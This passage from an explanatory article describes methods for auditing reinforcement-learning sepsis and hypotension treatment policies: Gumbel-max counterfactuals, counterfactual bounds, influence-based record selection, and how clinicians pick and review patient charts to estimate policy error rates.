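2. Replace the recorded action with the alternative.
3. Recompute the outcome, using the noise from the first step.

Suppose that 60 percent of patients survive without a drug and 80 percent survive with it. In one possible causal model, each patient has a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and survives if U is below the survival rate for the treatment received. A man died without the drug, so his U must be between 0.6 and 1. He would have survived with the drug if his U was below 0.8, which is true for half of that range. His chance of survival with the drug was therefore 50 percent. A roll-out would give 80 percent, because it does not take his death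 into account.

For a long stay, the computer infers the noise separately for each step and reuses it at the same step of the counterfactual course. As long as the policy chooses the recorded treatment, the state, action and noise are the same as in the real stay, so the predicted course matches the record exactly. After the treatments diverge, the noise inferred from hours 4 to 8 of the real stay, for example, still affects the same hours of the predicted one, even if the patient is in a different state by then.

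### Why the data cannot settle the answer

The answer of 50 percent assumes that the drug never kills anyone who would have survived without it. Of 100 untreated patients, 60 survive and 40 die. If those 60 would also survive on the drug, it must save 20 of the other 40 for 80 to survive in total. But 80 would also survive if the drug saved all 40 and killed 20 of the 60. The man's chance could therefore be anything from 50 to 100 percent. A perfect randomised trial would not narrow this range, because it measures only the two survival rates.

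With two treatments and two outcomes, assuming that the better treatment harms nobody (monotonicity) is enough to give a single answer. This assumption is not enough for patient states, which have many possible values. Oberst and Sontag illustrate the difficulty using four outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the treatment given | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
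| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A simple causal model divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, each as wide as that outcome's probability. The noise U is a random point on the line, and the segment it falls in determines the outcome. The patient had outcome 2, so U fell in that outcome's segment.

If the segments run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then outcome 2 covers 0.25 to 0.50 under the treatment given, so the patient's U lies in that range. Under the alternative, outcome 1 has no width, outcome 2 covers 0 to 0.25, and outcome 3 covers 0.25 to 0.50, so the patient would certainly have had outcome 3.

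If the segments are instead in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the patient's U still lies between 0.25 and 0.50. But under the alternative, outcome 4 covers 0.25 to 0.75, so the patient would certainly have had outcome 4.

Both orderings reproduce every probability in the table. No amount of data on these treatments could show which ordering is right, because nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment under both treatments. If outcome 3 is death and outcome 4 is discharge, the two orderings lead to opposite conclusions about whether the patient would have died under the alternative treatment.

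### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

The first ordering gives an odd result. The alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged, yet the patient moves from outcome 2 to outcome 3. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let pⱼ be the probability of outcome j under the treatment given and p′ⱼ its probability under the alternative. If the patient had outcome i, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome j only if

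p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

In other words, the alternative must multiply the probability of the new outcome by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the observed one. In the example, the factors for outcomes 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5. The patient had outcome 2, whose factor is 1, so only outcome 4 could have replaced it.

Stability does not determine how often outcome 4 would replace outcome 2. For that, Oberst and Sontag use a particular causal model, the Gumbel-max model:

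Y = argmaxⱼ (log pⱼ + gⱼ).

Each outcome j gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability pⱼ plus its own random number gⱼ, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. Each gⱼ comes from the standard Gumbel distribution, which a computer can sample by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). With this distribution, outcome j has the highest score with probability exactly pⱼ.

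Changing the treatment changes the probabilities but not the gⱼ. Another outcome can replace the observed one only if its log probability increases relative to the observed outcome's, so the model always satisfies stability.

To sample a counterfactual outcome, the computer draws sets of gⱼ until one gives the observed outcome the highest score. It then combines that set with the outcome probabilities under the alternative treatment and picks the outcome that now scores highest. This is slow if the observed outcome was rare, because the computer discards most sets. A faster method draws the highest score first, then draws the other scores from Gumbel distributions cut off at that value.

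For the four-outcome example, the answer can be worked out by hand. The patient has outcome 2 under both treatments if, for every other outcome j,

g₂ − gⱼ ≥ log(pⱼ / p₂) and g₂ − gⱼ ≥ log(p′ⱼ / p′₂).

Only the larger of the two ratios matters.

| Rival outcome | pⱼ / p₂ | p′ⱼ / p′₂ | Larger ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The problem is now an ordinary Gumbel contest in which outcome 2 has weight 1 and its rivals have weights 1, 1.2 and 2. Outcome 2 wins with probability 1 / (1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2), or 1/5.2. That is the share of all patients who would have outcome 2 under both treatments. Since a quarter of patients have outcome 2 under the treatment given, the probability that this patient would keep it is

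(1/5.2) / 0.25 = 10/13, or about 0.77.

Stability rules out outcomes 1 and 3, so outcome 4 has the remaining probability of 3/13, or about 0.23. A roll-out of the same step would give outcome 2 a probability of only 0.25.

A patient's record can stop influencing the counterfactual prediction once the predicted course diverges from the real one. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this happens in the Gumbel-max model when the real and counterfactual patients have no possible next state in common. The real patient's next state then gives no information about the random numbers that determine the counterfactual patient's next state, so the prediction for that step uses the model's ordinary transition probabilities. If the predicted course departs early from the record, the later part may be just an ordinary simulation from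 the model. Kazemi and colleagues restrict the choice of actions so that the record keeps some influence, and they found near-optimal treatment plans under this restriction in three simulated settings, including sepsis. An auditor of a fixed policy cannot change its actions, but can mark the steps where the record no longer affects the prediction.

### What the predictions add up to

Oberst and Sontag also prove that counterfactual rewards, averaged over recorded patients, equal the model's estimate of the policy's value. In symbols,

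V(π) = E_τ [ E_{u | τ} [ R(τ_π(u)) ] ],

where τ is a recorded trajectory, u is the noise inferred from it, and τ_π(u) is the course that the policy π produces with that noise. The result holds because the noise has the same distribution whatever the policy. Each record narrows down the noise for one patient, and averaging over all the patients whom the model would generate under recorded care restores the full distribution. In the drug example, the 60 survivors would have survived with the drug, and so would half of the 40 who died, which gives the drug's survival rate of 80 percent.

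The counterfactual predictions therefore split the model's estimate into claims about individual patients, and any error in the estimate carries over to those claims. If Gottesman and colleagues had divided their impossibly high model-based estimate among their patients, they would have produced a list of people the policy would supposedly have saved. Such a list can help a reviewer find the model's mistakes, for instance by starting with the patients with the largest predicted gains, but it cannot validate the policy.

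The result also holds for every causal model that reproduces the transition probabilities, including both orderings of the four outcomes. So if the average counterfactual reward agrees with the model-based estimate, that is not evidence that the individual predictions are right.

### The simulated sepsis experiment

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on a simple sepsis simulator. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen concentration and glucose), and the doctor can turn antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation on or off at each step. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are out of range at once, and is discharged when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. The reward is +1 for discharge, −1 for death and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

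The simulated doctors followed the best policy for the simulator, which took diabetes into account, except that they chose a different action at random 5 percent of the time. Oberst and Sontag generated 1,000 patient records from this care, then removed glucose and diabetes from the records. They counted the transitions in the remaining data and used policy iteration to learn a policy. They assumed that any action never tried in a state led to death, so the policy recommended only actions that had been tried in that state.

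They repeated the whole procedure 100 times to see how much the results varied, and did the same with glucose and diabetes left in. The table gives the average rewards and the range that covers 95 percent of the repetitions.

| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Full state visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded care | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| Learned policy, weighted importance sampling on the training records | 0.61 (−0.42 to 0.99) | 0.58 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
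| Learned policy, weighted importance sampling on new records | 0.32 (−0.92 to 0.99) | −0.04 (−0.94 to 0.80) |
| Learned policy, model-based estimate | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.96) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.73) |
| Learned policy, true result in the simulator | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.00) |

With the two variables hidden, the model-based estimate implied that discharges would outnumber deaths by 81 per 100 patients, but in the simulator deaths outnumbered discharges by 27 per 100. Importance sampling on new records was less misleading on average, but its range covered almost every possible value. The counterfactual estimate, computed for a single set of 1,000 patients, was about as optimistic as the model-based one, as the decomposition result predicts.

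The policy was still worse than recorded care when it had access to the full state, so hidden variables were only part of the problem. With full access, it had to learn about 1,440 states, compared with 144 when the two variables were hidden, from the same number of patients. Oberst and Sontag could not say how much of the error came from confounding and how much from the small sample.

They then drew five counterfactual trajectories for each of the 1,000 patients and took the most common result. They sorted the patients into nine groups by what had really happened (death, discharge home or remaining in hospital) and which of these the model predicted under the policy. About 10 percent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have gone home under the policy. With only five draws, the most common result may not be the most likely one. If, under the model, a patient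 has a 40 percent chance of discharge and a 60 percent chance of death, discharge will still be the more common result in about a third of such samples. The researchers used five draws only for illustration and note that more would give greater precision.

The model's prediction was wrong for one patient whose death was supposedly avoidable. The predicted course matched the record for the first steps, until the policy's treatment differed from the doctors'. The policy called for stopping treatment, and all five counterfactual trajectories ended in a quick discharge. But the patient's glucose, which the model could not use, was dangerously low at several later steps. Discharge required normal glucose, so stopping treatment would not have sent this patient home.

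The model had learned that patients whose heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen were all normal usually went home once treatment stopped, which was true because abnormal glucose was fairly rare. The doctors in the simulator could see glucose and would have stopped treatment mainly when it was normal. Glucose was therefore an unmeasured confounder that made stopping treatment look safer in the data than it was.

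In this experiment, the hidden glucose values took the place of a real chart, and the researchers knew which variables they had removed. A clinician reading real notes would have to find the relevant omission among hundreds of details, and might miss it. The experiment shows that a counterfactual trajectory can expose a serious error when the missing information is available, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers would notice one. Oberst's master's thesis, *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models* (2019), later applied the method to hospital data and the AI Clinician's policy.

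### Other causal models

Oberst and Sontag did not know whether any other general causal model satisfies stability. Haugh and Singal showed that others do. The four-outcome example shows how much these models can differ. Of 100 patients under the treatment given, 25 have outcome 1, 25 have outcome 2, 30 have outcome 3 and 20 have outcome 4. In one stable model, all 25 patients with outcome 2 would also have outcome 2 under the alternative. In another, all 25 would move to outcome 4, the 25 patients with outcome 1 would move to outcome 2, and five of those with outcome 3 would move to outcome 4. Both models produce the same totals under the alternative, with 0, 25, 25 and 50 patients in outcomes 1 to 4. Stability allows any value from 0 to 1 for the probability that the Gumbel-max model puts at 0.77.

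Haugh and Singal also object that stability can permit the kind of result it should exclude. In their example, the probabilities of a bad, better or best outcome are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose medical knowledge indicates that the treatment never makes anyone worse. A patient who had the "better" outcome without treatment should then never have a bad one with it. But stability compares only ratios of probabilities and ignores which outcomes are worse. It permits the change from "better" to "bad" because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged. The Gumbel-max model gives this change a probability of about 6 percent for such a patient.

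Researchers have proposed several other ways to choose a causal model. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, define a family of models that includes Gumbel-max and select the one that does best on a numerical criterion, such as low variance in the estimated effect of treatment. Low variance makes the estimates more precise, but it isn't evidence that the selected model describes patients' bodies correctly. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) instead proposes a condition called counterfactual ordering and examines whether predictions made without it conflict with domain knowledge. This kind of test suits medicine better, though it can only detect conflicts with what experts already know.

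In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) used the Gumbel-max model to find small changes to a recorded sequence of actions that would have improved the predicted outcome. They tested the method on data from cognitive behavioural therapy. In an audit, such a search might show which dose mattered most to a predicted recovery. But the search uses knowledge of how the patient's course turned out, which no policy has when choosing a treatment.

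### Bounds instead of a single answer

If the data cannot identify the right causal model, researchers can report the range of answers given by all the models that fit the data. Haugh and Singal did this for the breast cancer case by searching for the lowest and highest possible probability that scans would have saved the patient. Researchers can also add assumptions to the search as constraints, such as stability or the rule that a better treatment never worsens the outcome.

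*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas that make such bounds quick to compute for every transition in a model. In addition to stability, it assumes counterfactual monotonicity, which has two parts. First, the outcome that occurred must be at least as likely in the counterfactual as in an ordinary prediction for the alternative treatment. Second, an outcome that could have occurred but did not must be no more likely in the counterfactual than in that prediction. The Gumbel-max model can violate the second part. In a small example from the paper, it raises the probability of an outcome that did not occur from 0.60 to 0.65.

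The table applies these assumptions to the patient with outcome 2 in the four-outcome example.

| Assumption | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any causal model that fits the probabilities | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Gumbel-max model | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

A reviewer who sees only the last row might conclude that the alternative would probably have changed nothing. The row above it also allows an even chance of outcome 4. If outcome 4 is survival, which row the reviewer sees could affect whether they regard a death as avoidable.

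The bounds were narrower on a version of the sepsis simulator, with an average width of 0.138 for a single transition. Dropping both assumptions widened them only to 0.140, so their narrowness came mostly from the data and the model. But even narrow bounds can add up to a wide range over a stay of many steps.

Lally and colleagues also used the bounds to plan treatment for patients whose course they already knew. For each of 100 simulated sepsis patients, they looked for the plan with the best worst-case result across all compatible causal models. These robust plans had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for plans based on the Gumbel-max model. The robust plans were bound to score at least as high, because they were chosen to maximise this value, but the size of the gap shows how much a plan can depend on the choice of causal model. For one simulated patient with a disastrous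 course, the Gumbel-max plan did better on average than the robust plan, and neither reliably improved on what had happened.

These bounds assume that the transition probabilities are correct and that there are no unmeasured confounders. They would not have prevented the error in Oberst and Sontag's experiment, where the probabilities were wrong because glucose was missing. If a model wrongly gives a 95 percent chance of discharge after treatment stops, every causal model that fits this probability will have the same error, and the bounds may be both wrong and narrow.

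### Uncertain probabilities and hidden causes

Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions separately. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) allow for transition probabilities estimated from limited data. They put a confidence interval around each probability and compute bounds that cover every set of probabilities within those intervals and every compatible causal model. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with 90 percent confidence, the counterfactual bounds hold with at least 90 percent confidence.

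In a simple navigation task, the true value of a policy was 333. The bounds on that value averaged 249 to 387 when the researchers used the exact probabilities, 183 to 398 when they estimated the probabilities from 10,000 simulated paths, and 241 to 389 when they used a million paths. The main experiments, which included sepsis, used 100,000 paths.

Hospital data are much sparser. The AI Clinician's Boston records average roughly 13 observations per combination of state and action, and many combinations have far fewer. If an outcome never occurs in 13 observations, the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability still extends to about 25 percent. Bounds that account for this uncertainty could therefore be too wide to determine whether a particular patient would have lived under different treatment.

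Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, question the idea that all luck is hidden noise. A structural causal model treats the next state as fixed once the noise is known. But some of what happens to a patient may be pure chance, with no hidden cause that would carry over to another treatment. If all of it is chance, the record shows only what followed the treatment given. In the four-outcome example, the prediction for the alternative goes back to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for outcomes 2, 3 and 4, as in a roll-out. The Gumbel-max answer of 0.77 for outcome 2 depends on assuming that the patient's luck would have carried over.

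The researchers separate pure chance from lasting hidden traits such as diabetes. A patient's whole course can provide evidence about these traits. The researchers limit how much a hidden trait may change the transition probabilities, then choose the treatment plan with the best worst-case result within that limit. To set the limit, they hide each recorded vital sign in turn and measure how much the probabilities change. This assumes that no hidden trait affects the probabilities more than the most influential vital sign does.

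They tested the approach on the sepsis simulator with diabetes hidden, using ten patients with diabetes and ten without. Rewards ran from −10 for death to +10 for discharge. The plans improved on the recorded results by an average of 7.4 points for the patients with diabetes and 5.0 for the others, although the method had predicted changes of 3.4 and −0.5. Results varied widely between patients, and the simulated doctors had acted at random half the time, which left much room for improvement. In real intensive care, the limit may also be too low, because a decision to give comfort care can affect survival more than any vital sign in the state.

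## Choosing which patients to review

A model can predict a course for each of the thousands of patients in a database. Expert clinicians have time to read only a few dozen charts, so researchers need a rule for choosing them. The published rules reveal different kinds of fault, and each misses some.

### Unusually aggressive treatment

Ji and colleagues looked for states where the learned policy recommended much more treatment than doctors usually gave. For each state, they calculated how often doctors had taken the recommended action in the training data, and kept the 15 states where the figure was 1 percent or less. For the ten rarest recommendations, they compared the recommended doses with the doctors' most common ones. They then chose a state with a large difference, found a patient who had received the common treatment there, and simulated roll-outs from that point in her stay.

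In that state, doctors most often gave no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep an intravenous line open. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min. The state occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors chose their most common treatment 161 of those times and the recommended one 6 times.

The rule is good at finding recommendations that rest on very few patients. All six patients who received the recommended treatment survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the common treatment died. But if both treatments had the same 92 percent survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60 percent of the time. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude rare treatments, but a treatment that occurred only six times in a state passed their filter.

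A search for aggressive treatment misses undertreatment, such as the minimal treatment that some earlier policies recommended for the sickest patients. An auditor can find such cases by also listing rare recommendations for less treatment than usual. The 1 percent cut-off is also strict. In the 100 states where doctors followed the policy least often, they followed it 1.5 percent of the time on average, and these states made up 26.2 percent of the recorded transitions. The list also leaves out any harmful treatment that doctors often gave.

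### Surprisingly good predicted outcomes

Ji and colleagues also looked for patients with much better predicted outcomes under the policy. They simulated roll-outs from the first state of every stay in the test data. For each starting state, they averaged the difference between the reward in five roll-outs and the reward in the record across all patients who started there. They then inspected stays from the states with the largest differences. The largest possible difference on the AI Clinician's reward scale is 200, which occurs when every recorded patient died and every simulated patient survived.

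This leads reviewers to deaths that the model predicts were preventable. These are its boldest predictions and the ones most likely to conflict with a patient's chart. Oberst and Sontag's table of nine combinations of recorded and predicted outcomes gives a similar list, although their predictions also account for chance factors inferred from each patient's record.

Some of the selected deaths will be due to bad luck, even though the model predicted the risk correctly. Suppose 90 percent of patients in some state survive under either recorded care or the policy, and the model predicts exactly this. One patient in ten still dies, and for 59 percent of those deaths all five roll-outs end in survival. More roll-outs would not remove the gap, because it comes from the recorded death. Averaging over many patients with the same starting state reduces it, so a reviewer should check how many patients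 are in each average.

The rule also overlooks survivors, even those whom the recommended treatment would have killed, because they already have the highest possible reward. Listing survivors whose roll-outs end in death would reveal only the harms that the model predicts.

### Records that change the estimate

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, select records according to how much the policy's estimated value depends on them. They work mainly with fitted Q-evaluation, and their unit is a transition: one state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The influence of transition j is the change in the estimated value when the researchers remove it:

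Iⱼ = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂,

where v̂ is the estimate from all the data and v̂₋ⱼ is the estimate without transition j. Dividing by the size of the original estimate gives the normalised influence:

Ĩⱼ = |Iⱼ| / |v̂|.

This version of fitted Q-evaluation averages over similar recorded cases in which the patient received the same treatment. Suppose five such cases have total rewards of −2, −2, −2, −2 and −12. Removing the last case changes the average from −4 to −2, so its influence is 50 percent. If there were 99 cases at −2 instead of four, removing the unusual one would change the average by just under 5 percent. A case therefore has the most influence when there are few similar patients.

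In a real estimate, removing a transition also changes the value of every earlier state that can lead to it. Refitting the model thousands of times would take too long, so the paper derives formulas that give the exact result without refitting.

Importance sampling works with whole stays, so there the question is what happens when a patient is removed from the data. For the weighted estimator, the answer is

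Iⱼ = wⱼ(v̂ − gⱼ) / (W − wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the patient's weight, gⱼ is the total reward and W is the sum of all the weights. Take 25 patients, of whom one has a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1 each. If the heavily weighted patient has a reward of 100 and the others average 50, the estimate is about 90. Without that patient it falls to 50, a change of 45 percent.

Gottesman and colleagues set a threshold of 5 percent and use the results in the following way:

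1. If no transition exceeds the threshold, the estimate appears reliable in this respect, though it may fail in others.
2. If some do, an expert judges whether each is typical, meaning that this treatment in this state would be likely to lead to the recorded next state. If all are typical, researchers can keep some confidence in the estimate. If not, they can reject the estimate, remove the suspect records and recalculate, or limit their conclusions to patients whose predictions do not depend on those records.
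3. If an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment that the policy recommends next, the data cannot support an evaluation. No expert is needed to see this, but the dead end shows what data are missing.

When a chain of transitions leads to one unusual result, removing any one transition can have the same effect as removing the whole chain. The expert then needs to see only one transition from the chain.

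The choice of threshold needs care because the normalised influence depends on how researchers define the reward. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, a policy under which half the patients survive has a value near zero, and dividing by that value would make almost every record look influential.

Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of tumour growth, where they could calculate the true value of a policy. The policy gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped it until month 30. They created four situations.

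| Simulated data | Influential transitions | Error in estimated value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data, predictable response to treatment | None | Under 1% | Appears reliable |
| Less data, predictable response | A sequence that ends in a dead end | 38% | Cannot be evaluated |
| Some randomness in the response | Several, close to the expected course | 8% | An expert would accept them |
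| Extreme outliers | Several, far from the expected course | 23% | An expert would reject them |

The method separated the good estimates from the bad ones, but the expert verdicts in the last two rows are the researchers' own expectations, and they had the true course to guide them. They also applied three forms of importance sampling to the same data, and each had a different set of five most influential patients. A list of influential charts therefore has to be redone whenever the estimator changes.

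### An expert check on hypotension records

The same paper applied the method to hypotension (low blood pressure) in intensive care, using records from MIMIC-III. The researchers used 346 stays to build a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. The policy recommended the most common action among the 50 most similar recorded cases, so it summarised usual practice and was not learned through reinforcement learning. The reward depended mainly on the patient's next blood pressure.

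Six transitions, fewer than one in a thousand, exceeded the 5 percent threshold, and the researchers examined them with an intensive care doctor. One had an influence of 29 percent. The patient's blood pressure had dropped sharply, but nobody had given any treatment. Before and after the drop, the patient had stable blood pressure, was alert and had normal urine output. The doctor concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant fall. When the researchers replaced it with the previous normal value of 80 mm Hg and repeated the analysis, the transition was no longer influential.

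In another case, a patient's consciousness and blood pressure worsened suddenly, but the record showed no treatment until the next step. The doctor attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. When the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition also dropped below the threshold.

These cases show that a single questionable entry can distort an estimate, and that finding one may take little reading. The corrections may still have been wrong. If the staff really did respond late to the second patient, the researchers replaced a true event with a false one. One doctor's explanation is a reason to check the original entries before changing the data.

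Removing one record at a time can also miss a fault that several records share. Suppose 190 similar cases have a reward of −2 and ten faulty ones have a reward of −12, for an average of −2.5. Removing one faulty case changes the average by only 2 percent, which is below the threshold, but removing all ten changes it by 20 percent.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) found such sensitivity in published economics research. Removing less than 1 percent of the data could reverse some studies' conclusions, even when the standard errors were small. In a study of small loans in Mexico, one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. Checking every possible group of records is impractical, because even 400 records contain more than a billion groups of four. The paper's method, which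 covers common estimators such as regression, instead approximates the effect of removing each record, ranks the records and adds up the largest effects. In a hospital audit, researchers could also remove groups of records that may share a fault, such as all those from one ward or one type of monitor.

Even this may not reveal a confounder that affects the whole database. In Oberst and Sontag's simulation, glucose was missing for every patient, so the resulting error did not necessarily depend on a small group of them.

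### States where doctors differ

Reviewers can also focus on cases where doctors disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, argue that records can support a recommendation only where doctors treated similar patients differently. Their first version reduced the hypotension data to 33 groups of such cases, few enough for clinicians to discuss the recommendation in each.

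Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, refined the method after feedback from clinicians. They used 15,653 stays from MIMIC-III and divided the first 72 hours into hourly steps. The policy could choose no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both, without specifying doses. Following the clinicians' advice, they concentrated on hours when mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg. The method has four stages:

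1. Train a model to predict the doctors' treatment, and use it to measure how similar two patients are. Measurements that help to predict treatment count for more.
2. For each hour, find the recorded cases with a similarity of at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A treatment counts as an option if at least 20 of these neighbours received it. An hour with two or more options is a decision point.
3. Group similar decision points into regions. Split a region if patients who received different treatments also differed substantially in their average measurements, since the treatments may then reflect those differences. Also split it if patients often leave and return within three steps.
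4. Use the regions as states and calculate the best treatment for each. Outside them, follow usual care.

This reduced 102,844 hours of training data to 19 regions. The researchers learned three policies, with rewards based on blood pressure, the probability of death and final survival. Their values, estimated by weighted importance sampling, were between −0.48 and −0.30, compared with −0.67 for current practice. Effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice and a few hundred or less in other work on the same data. They were larger than in other work partly because the policies depart from usual care only in the regions, which leaves fewer steps where a patient's treatment can fail to match the policy. The researchers also capped the largest weights, which raises the effective sample size.

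The team, which included clinicians, then examined individual regions. In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements were not worrying. Doctors tended to give these patients a vasopressor, with or without fluid. Two of the policies recommended no treatment, which the team considered reasonable. In regions 6 and 7, the policies tended to recommend both a vasopressor and fluid. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of both and needed high concentrations of oxygen, so doctors may have held back fluid to protect the lungs. Patients in region 7 had already received high vasopressor doses. The team wanted to investigate similar cases before accepting the policies' recommendations.

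Regions 17 and 18 contained the patients with the most severe hypotension, and two of the policies recommended no treatment for them. The team suggested that these patients may have been too ill for any treatment to help. Confounding is another possible explanation.

These assessments identify recommendations that deserve further study, but Zhang and colleagues do not report what proportion clinicians judged right or wrong. They also read the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the policy. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for the specific treatments. A reviewer may therefore have to infer why a doctor chose one option over another.

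The rule cannot find a mistake that nearly all doctors make, because there is no disagreement to examine. It would also work poorly for choosing cases from an unrestricted policy such as the AI Clinician's. In the state that Ji and colleagues inspected, only six patients had received the recommended treatment. If a treatment needed at least 20 patients to count as an option, this one would be excluded, and the reviewers might never see the recommendation.

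Apparent disagreement can also come from unrecorded differences between patients. *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance* (2021) presents a method for finding patients for whom a different decision-maker would have made a different decision, and applies it to the choice of first diabetes treatment. If otherwise comparable patients receive different treatments depending on their doctor, the variation is more likely to reflect real differences in practice. The method requires records of who made each decision, and the paper advises testing the groups of patients it finds on independent data.

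*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar restriction into the policy itself. The policy departs from usual care only if the records hold enough similar cases in which patients received the alternative treatment (50 in the paper's hypotension study) and the estimated outcome is at least as good as under usual care. Otherwise it defers to the doctor. It deferred more than 95 percent of the time in the hypotension study, which leaves clinicians far fewer recommendations to check.

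Reviewers still need to check the cases. The paper proves a limit on how much worse the policy could be than usual care, but with 50 cases, 95 percent confidence and the discount factor of 0.98 that Zhang and colleagues used, this limit is larger than the whole range of possible values.

### Estimating how often the policy is wrong

Ji and colleagues selected extreme cases because they expected them to contain more faults, so the proportion of errors among charts chosen by these rules does not measure the policy's overall error rate. If reviewers found errors in half of such charts, the rate among ordinary disagreement cases could still be 1 percent or 20 percent.

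Researchers can use an audit both to look for faults and to estimate how often they occur if they divide the cases into groups before anyone reads a chart, then draw cases at random from each group. They also need to define a serious error in advance, for example as a recommendation likely to cause death or lasting harm. The invented audit below starts with 10,000 patients and one randomly chosen decision from each stay. "Flagged" cases are those that one of the rules above selected.

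| Group | Patients in the group | Charts read | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged disagreement cases | 200 | 15 | 9 |
| Other disagreement cases | 4,800 | 30 | 1 |
| Cases of agreement | 5,000 | 15 | 0 |

Combining the disagreement charts gives 10 errors in 45, or 22 percent. But reviewers read 1 in 13 of the flagged cases and only 1 in 160 of the others. Applying each group's error rate to its full size gives about 120 errors among the flagged cases and 160 among the others, or 280 in 5,000, for an estimated error rate of 5.6 percent across disagreement cases. This estimate is valid only if the 15 flagged charts were chosen at random from all 200, not because they were the most extreme.

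Most of the estimated errors come from the group where reviewers found only one error, so the estimate is very uncertain. At 95 percent confidence, one error in 30 charts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 percent in that group.

Reviewing cases where the doctors and the policy agree can reveal mistakes they share, which a review of disagreements alone would miss. It also gives reviewers ordinary care to judge. If they find serious errors in many of these charts, either current care has a problem or the reviewers' standard is too strict.

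Decisions within a stay resemble each other, so thirty decisions from five patients provide much less information than one decision from each of thirty patients. Choosing one decision per patient also gives each patient equal weight, whereas drawing from a list of all decisions would favour patients with long stays.

Suppose now that reviewers read 30 random disagreement charts and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

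p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095, or about 10 percent.

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of charts. The table shows how slowly the limit falls as reviewers read more.

| Random charts, no serious errors found | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Chance of finding at least one error if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 79% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost 100% |

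A few dozen charts can therefore reveal a common fault but cannot show that serious errors are rare. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, finding none in 30 charts is compatible with a true rate of about 19 percent.

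## Reading the chart beside the prediction

After choosing a patient, a clinician compares the real course of the illness with the one the model predicts under the learned policy, and uses the notes to judge whether the prediction is believable.

Ji and colleagues read two patients' charts in full beside the predictions from their rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, which used 20,090 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III. They simulated five roll-outs for each patient, listed what looked wrong, and then checked the whole dataset for the same faults.

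### Steps in a review

For each patient, Ji and colleagues noted the reason for admission, the treatment and how the stay ended, and compared the roll-outs with these facts. Diagnoses and goals of care also turned out to matter, so a full review can follow this order:

1. Find out why the patient came to hospital and why they needed intensive care. Low blood pressure after planned surgery may pass within hours, while low blood pressure from an untreated infection probably won't.
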